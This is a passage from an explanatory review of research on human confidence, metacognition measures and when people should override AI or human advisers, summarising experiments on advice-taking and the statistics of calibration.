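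The confidence-accuracy correlation is the ordinary correlation between a person's confidence ratings and their answers, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It is 0.41 for Reader A and 0 for Reader B. It also rises with skill. Unlike the AUC, it changes when a person stretches part of the confidence scale without reordering their answers, so some forms of bias affect it.

Maniscalco and Lau devised meta-d′ to account for skill. It is the d′ that a perfect judge of their own answers would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence. If someone has a d′ of 2, but their confidence is only as informative as that of a perfect judge with a d′ of 1, their meta-d′ is 1 and their ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that their confidence carries all the information that, according to the model, was available when they answered. Neither meta-d′ nor the ratio applies to Readers A and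 B, because they choose among five diagnoses and the method needs a two-choice task. The ratio also becomes unstable when people are close to guessing, because d′ is then near zero.

The meta-d′/d′ ratio is the most popular measure of metacognitive ability, but because it corrects for skill, it doesn't show whether a person's overrides will improve accuracy. Someone with a d′ of 0.5 is right 60% of the time. If their ratio is 1, their self-knowledge is as good as their skill allows, but their type 2 AUC is only 0.58. On about 1.5% of items, they are more likely to be right than an aid with 77.8% accuracy, so they should almost always defer.

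Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure called meta-I, which is the amount of information, in bits, that a confidence rating gives about whether the answer is right. The calculation starts with the uncertainty about an answer before anyone knows its rating. If the person is right with probability q, this is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which is 1 bit when q is 50% and 0 when it is 100%. Meta-I is H for the person's overall accuracy minus the average H that remains once the rating is known. In Dayan's worked example, a participant judged the tilt of a faint pattern 998 times and was right 855 times, which gives 0.593 bits. Dayan then split the answers into two groups at a confidence of 0.72. The participant was right on 415 of the 420 high-confidence answers (0.093 bits) and on 440 of the 578 others (0.793 bits). The weighted average of these is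 0.499, so meta-I is 0.094 bits, or about 16% of the original uncertainty. Reader A's meta-I is 0.12 bits out of 0.97, and Reader B's is 0.

Meta-I needs no model of how people form their confidence. Dayan found that the confidence threshold giving each participant the highest meta-I was lower for people who tended to report low confidence and higher for people who tended to report high confidence. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, which applies meta-I to a face-matching task, lists freedom from bias among the measure's advantages. That is true as long as a person's ratings remain distinct, but as Dayan points out, someone who declares full confidence in every answer has no sensitivity.

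Meta-I has other limits. It rises when people use more confidence levels well. Dayan intends this, but it makes studies with different confidence scales hard to compare. Small samples also distort it. Finally, it does not register whether higher confidence goes with higher or lower accuracy. Someone who is right on 40% of their high-confidence answers and 80% of their low-confidence ones has the same meta-I as Reader A, though an override threshold would serve them badly.

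### How the measures perform on real data

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, not including meta-I, on six existing data sets of two-choice perception tasks. To check that the measures respond to discrimination, Rahnev lowered confidence by one point on a few right answers and raised it by one point on a few wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In the data set with the most answers, changing 2% of the ratings this way cut the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98.

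Rahnev then compared easy items with hard ones, and compared ratings recoded to be higher on average with ratings recoded to be lower. The table shows how much four of the measures changed, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Easier items | Higher average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| Type 2 AUC | +2.29 | +0.51 |
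| Confidence-accuracy correlation | +1.34 | +0.81 |
| Ratio meta-d′/d′ | −0.18 | +0.27 |

The recoding must have merged some ratings, which would explain why the AUC rises with average confidence. People also merge ratings when they crowd their answers at the top of a scale, so even the AUC isn't free of bias in practice.

The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ does best in this comparison, but it still varies with skill. Guggenmos analysed the Confidence Database, a shared collection of experiments from many laboratories, and found that the ratio fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d′. The difference, meta-d′ minus d′, fell by 0.17. Both also fell in simulations. Guggenmos concludes that no current measure is independent of skill.

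The number of answers per person matters even more when comparing individuals. Rahnev calculated each measure twice for every person, from their odd-numbered and even-numbered answers, and correlated the two results. The average correlation was 0.42 with samples of 50 answers and 0.86 with samples of 100. Guggenmos found that the ratio was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.6 or lower when each half had fewer than 400 answers. Rahnev attributes this to Guggenmos including many studies that mixed different conditions. Both recommend at least 400 answers per person for such comparisons.

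Day-to-day consistency is worse. In the one data set where Rahnev could check it, 70 people did the same task on six days. Even with 400 answers, the consistency of the ratio was only 0.42, compared with above 0.86 for mean confidence at every sample size. A study that gives each doctor 50 scans can therefore measure how confident each doctor is, but it can barely measure their discrimination. Noise in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else, so such a study may find that bias predicts harmful overrides and discrimination doesn't, even if discrimination matters more.

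The ratio's reliability may also depend on how people give their ratings. In the studies that Guggenmos compared, it averaged 0.83 when people reported their answer and confidence in a single response, and 0.51 when they rated their confidence afterwards. The two formats were used in different studies, so other differences between those studies may contribute to the gap, but using a single response adds no work for the experimenter.

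### The hard-easy effect and regression to the mean

People tend to look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This hard-easy effect, which is partly a statistical illusion, makes overconfidence bias difficult to interpret. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and showed that the same data can show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the direction of the analysis. They explain this with a model in which people's true judgements are sound but random error distorts the numbers they state.

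Suppose a person answers 100 questions on which they have a 90% chance of being right and 100 on which they have a 60% chance. They know which is which, but on a quarter of the questions in each group they mistakenly state the other number. They state "90%" for 75 of the first group and 25 of the second, and get 82.5% of these right, which makes them look overconfident by 7.5 points. But on the questions where they really have a 90% chance, their average stated confidence is 82.5%, so they look underconfident by the same amount. Over all 200 questions, their mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so they have no overall bias.

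When two quantities are imperfectly related, cases that are extreme on one will be less extreme on the other, on average. This is called regression to the mean. A researcher who looks only at high-confidence answers will therefore find hit rates that fall short of the confidence.

Whether this matters for overriding depends on where the error occurs. If it affects only the numbers people report, their felt confidence may still guide their overrides well, and a study based on the reported numbers will underrate their discrimination. If the error is in the feeling itself, a person who feels 90% sure is right only 82.5% of the time and should set their threshold accordingly, whatever the cause. Harvey (1997) made a related objection to the regression argument, saying that its supporters seem to use "overconfidence" for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain.

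*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) identifies other sources of the illusion. In the usual experiment, people choose between two answers and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. Rating errors at either end of this scale can only go towards the middle, which pulls mean confidence in that direction. This looks like overconfidence on very hard questions and underconfidence on very easy ones.

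They also point out that comparing accuracy with overconfidence uses accuracy twice, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. Imagine four people who all have a true accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%. By luck, two score 80% and two score 70%. The first two now look underconfident by 5 points and the others overconfident by 5. The correlation between measured accuracy and measured bias is −1, though none of the four has any true bias.

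To see how much of the effect is real, Juslin and colleagues collected results from 130 independent samples of people answering two-choice general knowledge questions. In 35 of them, the experimenters had drawn the questions at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of countries. In the other 95, they had chosen the questions another way or hadn't explained how. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the others, so people looked overconfident by 1 point on the random questions and 9 points on the others. Experimenters who write quizzes seem to favour questions that trip people up. Difficulty explains only part of the gap, because in samples matched at 65% correct, overconfidence was still 5 points on random questions and 10 points on the others.

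They then took 17 of the random samples, all from their own laboratory, and corrected them for the scale ends and for the double appearance of accuracy. Before correction, bias fell by 0.63 points for every extra point of accuracy; afterwards it fell by 0.20, with a margin of error of 0.27, which is compatible with no hard-easy effect. The correction rests on few samples and only on general knowledge questions. Still, Merkle (2009) reached a similar view mathematically in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, concluding that all types of judges show the effect in almost all realistic situations. Finding the effect therefore gives little information about a particular judge.

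This problem is especially likely in research on AI aids, because an aid can help most with cases that people find hard. A study that uses such cases will tend to find that participants are overconfident, partly because of the choice of cases. The same people might show little bias on their ordinary work.

### Sweeping the threshold

We can't determine from any single measure whether a person's harmful overrides come from a bad threshold or from poor discrimination. A well-designed experiment can come close to separating the two, but it must record each person's own answer and confidence on every item before they see the aid's answer.

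*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* measured participants' confidence before showing them advice. Participants watched moving dots for half a second, marked the direction they saw, and stated the probability that they were within 10 degrees of the truth. A tick on the scale reminded them that a blind guess would be right 11% of the time. They then saw an adviser's answer and made a final choice. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, instead had 246 people solve law school admission problems with ChatGPT and rate their confidence in each finished answer. This suited their question of whether people can judge work they do with AI, and participants overestimated their scores by four points. But ratings of finished answers can't show how sure anyone was before the AI contributed,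 so they can't explain overrides.

The researcher next takes the items on which the person and the aid disagree and calculates what the person would have scored by following each possible threshold. The researcher can then compare the best of these scores with the person's actual score on those items and the score from always deferring to the aid.

The researcher must choose the best threshold on one part of the data and score it on another, because otherwise a threshold can appear to help by luck. Suppose someone has no confidence discrimination, loses 70% of their disagreements with the aid, and never gives two answers the same rating. Lowering the threshold from the top adds one override at a time, each with a 30% chance of gaining a point and a 70% chance of losing one. Over a long record, the running total has a 0.3/0.7, or 43%, chance of rising above zero at some stage. So for nearly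 half of such people, some threshold will appear to beat always deferring, but the advantage will disappear on fresh data.

| Result on fresh disagreements | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A threshold beats both the person's actual choices and always deferring | The person's threshold is wrong |
| No threshold beats always deferring, and the person's choices do worse than it | The person's confidence doesn't discriminate well enough |
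| The person's choices beat every threshold and always deferring | The person knows something that their ratings leave out, such as when the aid tends to fail |

A wrong threshold doesn't prove overconfidence, because someone who judges their own accuracy correctly but underestimates the aid's accuracy will also overrule the aid too readily. So it helps to ask people how accurate they think the aid is, as the dot experiments did after each block of trials.

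Researchers should also interpret a finding of poor discrimination carefully, because people need less confidence to justify overriding a less accurate aid. In the laboratory, experimenters can program the aid's errors, so they can test this by having the same people work with aids of different accuracy. They should also use a fine rating scale with room at the top, so that overconfident people's ratings don't bunch at the maximum and hide their confidence discrimination.

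The test needs a lot of data. In the threshold model, a person with a d of 1.5 who wins 30% of disagreements can gain 10.6 points over always deferring. For an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the 5% significance level, the test needs about 160 fresh disagreements. If the person and the aid disagree on 44% of items, the study needs about 360 items, plus the ones used to choose the threshold. With a d of 1, it needs about 600 disagreements.

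Few studies can collect this much data from each participant, so most will have to pool data across people. It is better to find a threshold for each person and average the gains than to use one threshold for everyone. Suppose half of a group are unbiased with a d of 1.5, and the other half are identical except that they add one unit to every rating. Separate thresholds give both halves 80.6% accuracy on disagreements. The best common threshold gives the group about 78.7%, so using it would underestimate everyone's discrimination.

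### Asking people to override less

Experimenters can also test confidence discrimination without asking people how confident they are, by paying or instructing them to override less often and then checking how often their remaining overrides are right. This success rate will rise if people's confidence discriminates, because they will give up the overrides they are least sure of, which are mostly the bad ones. If it doesn't, they will give up good and bad overrides alike, and the rate will stay flat.

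The threshold model predicts the size of the difference. The table shows four people who are each right in 30% of their disagreements with the aid. All of them start by overriding the aid in about 53 of every 100 disagreements and then cut down to about 24.

| d | Share of overrides that are right, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 72% |

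All four people score better when they override less, even the one with no discrimination, because each override they give up was more likely to be wrong than right. We therefore can't tell which fault a person has from a better score, but we can from a rising success rate among the remaining overrides. Those overrides are justified only if the rate passes 50%. The person with a d of 0.3 improves slightly but stays well below 50%.

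A fee is a convenient way to reduce overrides because its effect on a rational person is easy to calculate. If a right final answer earns $1 and an override costs 20 cents, the person should overrule the aid in a two-choice disagreement only if they are more than 60% likely to be right, instead of 50%. The fee will make someone whose threshold was already correct override too little, so it is useful for diagnosis but not necessarily as a remedy. Experimenters can learn more by randomly assigning several fees and measuring the success rate at each resulting level of overriding.

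The result can mislead if people cut down on overrides in a way unrelated to confidence. For example, a participant might override freely until the fees add up and then stop, which would leave their success rate flat even if their confidence discriminated well. Confidence ratings taken before the advice provide a check. If the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, but are no higher for the participant's remaining overrides than for those made before the fee, the participant has useful confidence but isn't acting on it.

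### Changing one fault at a time

The sweep and the fee identify the faults people already have. To show that a fault causes harmful overrides, an experimenter has to change it in randomly chosen people without changing the other fault.

Bias is easier to change than discrimination. Researchers can give everyone the same test after a practice round that makes one group feel more able than the other. For example, they can tell people, truthfully or not, that they did better or worse than most, and explain fully at the end if it was untrue. If this changes only bias, the groups should have the same accuracy and type 2 AUC on the test and differ only in mean confidence. If the threshold model is right and people don't adjust their thresholds, overconfidence will increase their overrides and lower their scores. The best score found in the threshold sweep should stay the same but occur at a higher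 threshold.

Some methods that seem simpler don't work. Giving one group harder questions makes it look overconfident by lowering its accuracy, which brings back the problems of the hard-easy effect. Paying people to give high confidence ratings is also unreliable because, as Rahnev notes, people can use the high or low end of a scale at will. The payment may change what they report without changing how sure they feel or how often they override the AI.

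Experimenters often keep accuracy equal across people with a staircase, which makes the task harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones. But a staircase mixes easy and hard items, which inflates measured discrimination, and Guggenmos warns that it may do so more for some people than for others. Patients whose concentration wavers, for example, might get a wider mix of difficulty than healthy people. Setting the difficulty in advance avoids this, but people keep learning during the test, so their accuracy drifts apart again. Random assignment to groups reduces the problem because differences in skill then even out on average.

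Discrimination is harder to change, because it depends on what a person knows about their own answers. One way to change it is to give people more information after they have committed to an answer. Dayan simulated a person who chooses with a d′ of 1, and so is right 69% of the time, and who gets a further signal before rating their confidence. The ratings carried about 0.1 bits of information about whether the answer was right when the extra signal was weak, and 0.62 bits, out of a possible 0.89, when it was strong. Accuracy was the same in both cases because the answer was already fixed.

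An experimenter could do the same by showing some participants the image again after they have answered, and then asking for their confidence. The second look would also help them find a better answer, so their final choice should be limited to their original answer and the aid's. In a two-choice task this limit has no effect when a participant disagrees with the aid, because changing their answer means accepting the aid's.

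Experimenters can also change discrimination by varying the mix of items. One group gets questions of uniform difficulty that people answer correctly 75% of the time. The other gets half at 90% and half at 60%. Average accuracy is the same, but the second group can tell which questions are easy. For this to help their overrides, the experimenter has to program the aid to be equally accurate on easy and hard questions. In perception experiments, confidence has tracked accuracy better when people answered under time pressure and then rated their confidence at leisure. In the same field, feedback after every trial of a difficult task has improved discrimination without changing calibration. Distracting people while they rate their confidence is less promising, because Rahnev describes the effect of memory load on metacognition as debated.

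An artificial adviser's discrimination is much easier to control than a person's. The dot experiments gave each participant seven advisers, most of which differed from the participant in a single trait. For example, one was about 20 percentage points more accurate, and another was less confident. Two others matched the participant's accuracy and mean confidence, but their confidence correlated with accuracy at about 0.7 for one and about 0 for the other. This isolates how an adviser's discrimination affects the person receiving the advice. It doesn't change the person's own discrimination, so it can't show whether poor discrimination in people causes harmful overrides.

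### Why median splits cannot show cause

Many researchers skip these manipulations and instead measure a trait, split participants at the median, and compare the two halves. If people with poor discrimination make more harmful overrides, this comparison does not by itself show that poor discrimination is the cause.

Skill is the main obstacle to that conclusion. The type 2 AUC rises steeply with skill, so the half with better discrimination will usually contain the better performers. They are right more often when they disagree with the aid, so they would make fewer harmful overrides even if their confidence were uninformative. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so the overconfident half will contain more people who are bad at the task, along with some who were unlucky. If the same items are used to measure overconfidence and count harmful overrides, bad luck raises both, and the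 two will correlate even if neither affects the other.

Noise makes it doubtful which half a person belongs in. The ratio's consistency from day to day was 0.42 with 400 answers. If scores follow a normal distribution, a second test would then move about 36% of people into the other half. With 50 answers, the consistency was 0.16 and about 45% would move, close to the 50% expected by chance.

*Skill and self-knowledge*, a study of whether poor performers also lack insight into their performance, measured skill in a separate block of problems before the main test. Guggenmos recommends a similar separation for anyone who wants to correct for skill, calculating accuracy from one half of a person's answers and metacognition from the other. This removes the luck that the two measures would otherwise share, but not real differences between people. Correcting for skill can also remove real differences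 in metacognition if skill and metacognition are correlated. A doctor with good discrimination may also have more experience, more caution or a better idea of when the aid fails, and a median split can't show which of these prevented the harmful overrides.

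## Laboratory experiments with advisers of known quality

Researchers who build an adviser know how good its advice is, so they can calculate how much better someone would have done by using it well. The dot experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* took this approach with 89 people and seven artificial advisers. Participants saw the right answer after every trial and earned money for accuracy, so they had both the feedback and the incentive to learn when to take advice.

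### How far people moved towards the advice

Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers. One adviser matched the participant in accuracy, mean confidence and confidence discrimination, and the other six each differed in one of these. After seeing the adviser's answer and confidence next to their own, participants drew a final line anywhere on the circle. The researchers measured the weight on advice as the distance the participant moved towards the adviser's answer, divided by the distance between the two answers. A weight of 0 means the participant kept their own answer, and 1 means they took the adviser's.

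To judge these final answers, the researchers built a Bayesian model that gives the answer a person would reach by making perfect use of everything they had seen. The model starts with no assumption about how good either party is. On each trial, it calculates the most probable direction of the dots from both answers, both confidence ratings and its current estimates of how good each party is, then updates those estimates after feedback.

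In one experiment, 46 people had only feedback to learn from, and advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%. In the other, the researchers also told 43 people about their own traits and the adviser's before each block, and accuracy rose from 43% to 53%. The table shows how far people in the feedback-only experiment fell short of the ideal.

| Adviser's difference from the participant | Points below the ideal |
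|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate | 12 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong answers well | 8 |
| None | 4 |
| Mean confidence 20 points lower | 4 |
| Mean confidence 20 points higher | 3 |
| 20 points less accurate | 1 |
| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 0 |

The last three gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. People lost the most with the best advisers, because they miss a larger benefit when they fail to use better advice.

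With help from the more accurate adviser, participants' accuracy rose by 16 points but remained 6 points below the adviser's own. Ideal selective use of the advice would have raised it another 12 points, to about 6 points above the adviser's. Always deferring would therefore have been more accurate than what participants did, but less accurate than ideal selective use.

The average weight on advice was 0.36 in the feedback-only experiment and 0.35 in the other. Since the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, a weight of 0.5 was warranted. People gave more weight to better advisers, but the increase was too small. For every 10 points by which an adviser was more accurate than the participant, the weight rose by about 0.03, compared with about 0.085 in the Bayesian model.

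Ignorance explains only part of this. After each block, participants estimated how often they and the adviser had been right. On average they estimated 55% for themselves and 56% for the adviser, when the true figures were 46% and 45%. They overrated both about equally, yet gave their own answer nearly twice the weight of the adviser's. They also noticed that the more accurate adviser was better than they were, but estimated its lead at 10 percentage points when it was 20.

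### What the person's own confidence contributed

Participants in the feedback-only experiment were on average 69% confident in their first answers but got 46% right. (The 42% quoted above is the researchers' figure for first answers in their comparison with final answers, and overconfidence is large on either figure.) Several hundred trials with immediate feedback did not remove this 23-point gap. Yet when the same people looked back over a block, they estimated their accuracy at 55%, only 9 points too high. So they were much more realistic about their record than about any single answer, but when an adviser disagrees, a person is defending a single answer.

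Their confidence discrimination was weak. The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.23 in the feedback-only experiment and 0.22 in the other, compared with 0.41 for Reader A and 0 for Reader B in the five-diagnosis example.

People nevertheless acted on their own confidence almost as strongly as they should have. When their own confidence rose by 10 points, participants reduced the weight they gave advice by about 0.005 less than the Bayesian model did. When the adviser's confidence rose by 10 points, they increased that weight by 0.037 less than the model did, a gap about seven times as large. Their main faults were giving too little weight to advice in general and responding too little to the adviser's confidence.

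The researchers then asked whether people with better self-knowledge used advice better. They scored each person by how close their weights came to the ideal ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A confidence-accuracy correlation 0.1 higher, about one standard deviation, was associated with a score about 0.036 higher (B = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.55). An extra 10 points of overconfidence was associated with a score about 0.032 lower (B = −0.32, interval −0.44 to −0.20).

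Skill could explain both links, since accurate people tend to discriminate better and be less overconfident. The link with discrimination remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy (B = 0.51, interval 0.10 to 0.93) and when they replaced the correlation with a version of meta-I designed to remove the effect of skill. The interval is wide, but these checks make skill an unlikely explanation for this link. The link with overconfidence is harder to interpret. People who were 10 points more overconfident were also about 5.6 points less accurate, so part of the link may exist only because worse performers used advice worse.

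Poor discrimination may therefore harm a person's decisions in two ways. In the threshold model, people with poor discrimination have less to gain from overriding an aid, even if they use their confidence perfectly. The Bayesian model accounts for this by learning from feedback how little their ratings mean, but participants with poor discrimination still fell further short than others did of the results possible with their own uninformative ratings. The researchers call the combination of low accuracy, poor self-knowledge and poor use of advice a "triple burden".

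The two faults were also associated with slightly different ways of using advice. When the researchers split participants at the median, the half with poorer discrimination responded too weakly to both their own confidence and the adviser's. The more overconfident half gave advice less weight overall and responded too weakly to the adviser's confidence, but showed no reliable difference in how they used their own. Several of these differences only just reached statistical significance, and a median split has the problems described earlier.

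How much participants gained from advice depended heavily on how well they used it. The third whose weights were furthest from ideal gained 0 to 2 points with most advisers and lost 4 with the less accurate one. The third whose weights were closest to ideal gained 13 points on average, and 7 with the less accurate adviser. People who use advice better gain more from it almost by definition, but the gap did not have to be this large.

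These results can't show that either fault causes harmful overrides, because the researchers measured the participants' traits and did not assign them.

The measured response also differs from an override, because participants could move part of the way toward the adviser's answer. If the two answers are 60 degrees apart and the adviser's is exactly right, moving 0.36 of the way leaves the participant 38 degrees from the truth, well outside the 10 degrees that counted as correct. But if both answers miss by 15 degrees on opposite sides, moving the same fraction brings the participant within about 4 degrees, turning two wrong answers into a right one. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses can't combine them this way. An average weight of 0.36 could come from moving about a third of the way on every trial, or from accepting the adviser's answer on about a third of trials and keeping one's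 own on the rest. Only the second pattern involves overriding in the sense used here.

### Telling people both parties' traits

If people gave too little weight to advice because they misjudged themselves or the adviser, showing them how both had performed should have helped. In the second dot experiment, a screen before each block showed participants their own record next to the adviser's, with the mean accuracy and mean confidence of both and a chart of how confident each had been when right and when wrong. The researchers taught participants to read the chart but didn't tell them how to use it when taking advice.

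Overconfidence was lower with the screen. Mean confidence was 63% and accuracy 47%, a bias of 16 points instead of 23. The screen did not bring people's use of advice closer to the ideal. The difference in score between the two experiments was 0.01, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.05. People responded somewhat better when the adviser was more confident than they were, but they still gave too little weight to advice overall. Even when the screen showed that an adviser was 20 points more accurate than they were, their final accuracy was 4 points below the adviser's.

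This result doesn't fit well with the idea that lowering overconfidence will by itself reduce harmful overrides. Participants in the disclosure experiment rated themselves as less confident, which in the threshold model should lead to fewer overrides, but they gave the advice no more weight on average. The screen may have changed the confidence ratings people gave without changing how sure they felt, or the preference for one's own answer may not depend much on confidence. The second explanation fits better with the feedback-only experiment, where people rated themselves and the adviser as equally accurate and still favoured their own answers, a habit psychologists call egocentric advice discounting.

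The researchers also propose a "global-to-local" deficit as an explanation. People may know that an adviser is generally better, or that its confidence is generally informative, but fail to use that knowledge to shift further toward its advice on a particular trial.

Two things limit what can be concluded from the null result. The researchers compared separately run experiments instead of randomly assigning people to see the screen or not. Participants in both experiments also saw the right answer after every trial, so they had less to learn from the screen than people would in a job where they seldom find out whether they were right.

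### When the adviser's confidence marks its mistakes

A person whose own confidence is a poor guide can still override an aid successfully if the aid's confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong. In the feedback-only experiment, participants gained 11 points with the adviser whose confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, though it was no more accurate than they were. When asked how confident each adviser had been when right and when wrong, they did not reliably distinguish this adviser from the one whose confidence was uninformative, but they believed it was almost 7 points more accurate than themselves. With the disclosure screen, the gain was 15 points.

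Li and Steyvers varied this trait more widely in an experiment to test their theory. They recruited 110 people online, showed them three-second animations of falling dots in four colours, and asked them to name the most common colour. Participants answered and rated their confidence, saw the aid's answer and confidence, and could then revise. They learned the right answer after each of 100 trials. Each person worked with one of five aids, assigned at random.

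The table shows the average results. The last column is the score that Li and Steyvers's formula predicts, from each group's accuracy before advice, for an ideal person whose own confidence carries no information. The formula assumes that the aid's confidence follows the bell curves in their model and that the aid's errors are independent of the person's.

| Aid's accuracy | Aid's type 2 AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal without useful self-confidence |
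|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Four of the aids were equally accurate, so a person who always deferred to any of them would have scored 66%. People scored 67% with the aid whose confidence was uninformative, and 12 points more than always deferring with the aid whose confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. They did just as well with the aid that was right only 55% of the time, and significantly better than with the more accurate aids whose AUCs were 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89.

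The less accurate aid can compete because people can disregard its mistakes when its confidence in them is low. If the aid's confidence separated right from wrong answers perfectly, a person could accept its 55 right answers in every 100 and use their own judgement on the other 45. Someone who is right 57% of the time would get about 26 of those, for a total of 81. With the 66% accurate aid and equally perfect separation, the same person would score about 85, so 11 points of extra accuracy in the aid add only about 5 points to the final score.

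People seem to have gained little from their own confidence (last column). Every group scored within 4 points of an ideal person with no useful self-confidence, and only the group with the uninformative aid did slightly better. Either their confidence was a poor guide in this task or they used it badly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it was designed to test the aid's confidence. But it does show that the rule that a person without confidence discrimination should always defer holds only if the aid gives no useful signal either.

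Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues set out to test the calibration of an aid's confidence in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated aid's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The researchers scripted the aid to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People working alone in a pilot study had been right about 26% of the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with "calibrated" advice, but by only 2 on those with "miscalibrated" advice.

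However, the researchers' definition of miscalibration meant that the experiment changed discrimination as well as calibration. They called an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which applied to 8 puzzles. On 7 others, the aid gave wrong answers with high confidence or right answers with low confidence. Every right answer in the calibrated set had a higher confidence rating than every wrong one, and the reverse was true in the miscalibrated set. The researchers describe their miscalibrated scores as what psychologists call poor metacognitive sensitivity.

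The comparison is therefore largely between confidence labels. Among right answers, "calibrated" just means that the aid expressed high confidence, and "miscalibrated" means that it expressed low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues' index of harmful overrides covers cases where a person's first answer was wrong and the aid's was right, and it exceeds 1 if people rejected the advice more often than they accepted it. The index was 0.54 for calibrated advice and 6.29 for miscalibrated advice, almost the same as for high-confidence advice (0.53) and low-confidence advice (5.96). The experiment does show that people are much more likely to reject a correct answer when the aid expresses low confidence in it.

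The 18-point difference between the two sets of puzzles also needs cautious interpretation. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same type of advice on each, so the puzzles in one set may have been easier to improve on. The aid also gave no wrong or miscalibrated advice on the first three puzzles.

A cleaner test of calibration would raise or lower all the aid's ratings without changing their order. The dot experiments did roughly this with two advisers whose mean confidence was 20 points above or below the participant's, but whose accuracy and discrimination matched the participant's. People gave more weight to an adviser with higher mean confidence, and the increase was larger than warranted, but the effect on accuracy was small. In the feedback-only experiment, they finished about as far below the ideal with these two advisers as with the one that copied all their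 traits. When people get feedback on every trial, how an adviser ranks its own answers seems to matter more than its overall level of confidence.

### Learning how good an adviser is without feedback

Participants in the dot experiments and the colour task learned the right answer after every trial. Without that feedback, people's own confidence is one of the few means they have of judging an adviser. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) proposed that people then use an "agreement-in-confidence heuristic": they trust an adviser more for agreeing with them, and agreement raises their trust more when they were sure of their own answer.

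Agreement is informative because two good judges agree more often than a good judge and a bad one. On a two-choice task, a person who is right with probability a and an independent adviser who is right with probability b agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time. They will agree on 62% of questions with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and on 54% with one who is right 60% of the time. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. A person who is right only half the time agrees with every adviser on half the questions, so they can learn nothing about an adviser's accuracy from how often they agree.

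Confidence discrimination makes it easier to see the difference between the two advisers. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time overall because they are right 90% of the time on half the questions and guess on the other half. When they guess, they agree with each adviser half the time. On the other questions, they agree with the better adviser 74% of the time and with the worse one 58%. Someone who knows which answers were guesses can ignore them and compare 74% with 58%, so they need about half as many questions to tell the advisers apart as someone who doesn't know.

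Overconfidence distorts what people learn about the adviser in a different way. A person who is right 70% of the time would agree with the 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions. If they believed they were right 90% of the time, they would infer from this rate of agreement that the adviser is right only 65% of the time. They would then think the adviser is far less accurate than they are, when it is really 10 points more accurate. Overconfidence can therefore cause harmful overrides both by inflating the person's view of each answer and by lowering their estimate of the adviser. These two calculations follow from the agreement formula. Pescetelli and Yeung did not compare people with better and worse discrimination, or people with more and less overconfidence.

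Three experiments tested whether people learn this way. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, heard the opinion of one of several virtual advisers, and then revised their answer and confidence. In each experiment, about half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual trials. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time.

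In the first experiment, with 46 people, the four advisers were right on 80% or 60% of trials, independently of the participant. Two of them were always right when they said they were sure, and the other two expressed certainty at random. The accurate advisers and those whose certainty was informative had more influence, even on participants who received no feedback. Those participants' explicit ratings of the advisers showed the same pattern, but the evidence was weaker.

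The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. Participants made about 3 mistakes in every 10 trials. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, and it contradicted 5 out of 6 of the participant's mistakes. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time, and it agreed with 5 out of 6 of the mistakes. When these advisers disagreed with the participant, the accurate one was right about 63% of the time and the agreeable one only 25%. A sensible participant would therefore usually accept the accurate adviser's objections and overrule the agreeable one's.

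Participants without feedback rated the agreeable advisers as more competent and did not reliably rate the accurate ones higher. Accuracy affected their answers slightly more than their ratings, but agreement still had the larger effect. Participants with feedback also favoured advisers who agreed with them, though accuracy influenced them more. People without feedback can therefore come to distrust advisers who would correct their mistakes.

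The third experiment tested directly whether people's own confidence affects what they learn. It had 48 participants after exclusions and three advisers. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, and all three agreed with the participant equally often, differing only in when they agreed. When the participant's first answer was right, one adviser agreed on 80% of the trials where the participant was sure and 60% of those where they were unsure. The second reversed this pattern, and the third agreed 70% of the time whatever the participant's confidence.

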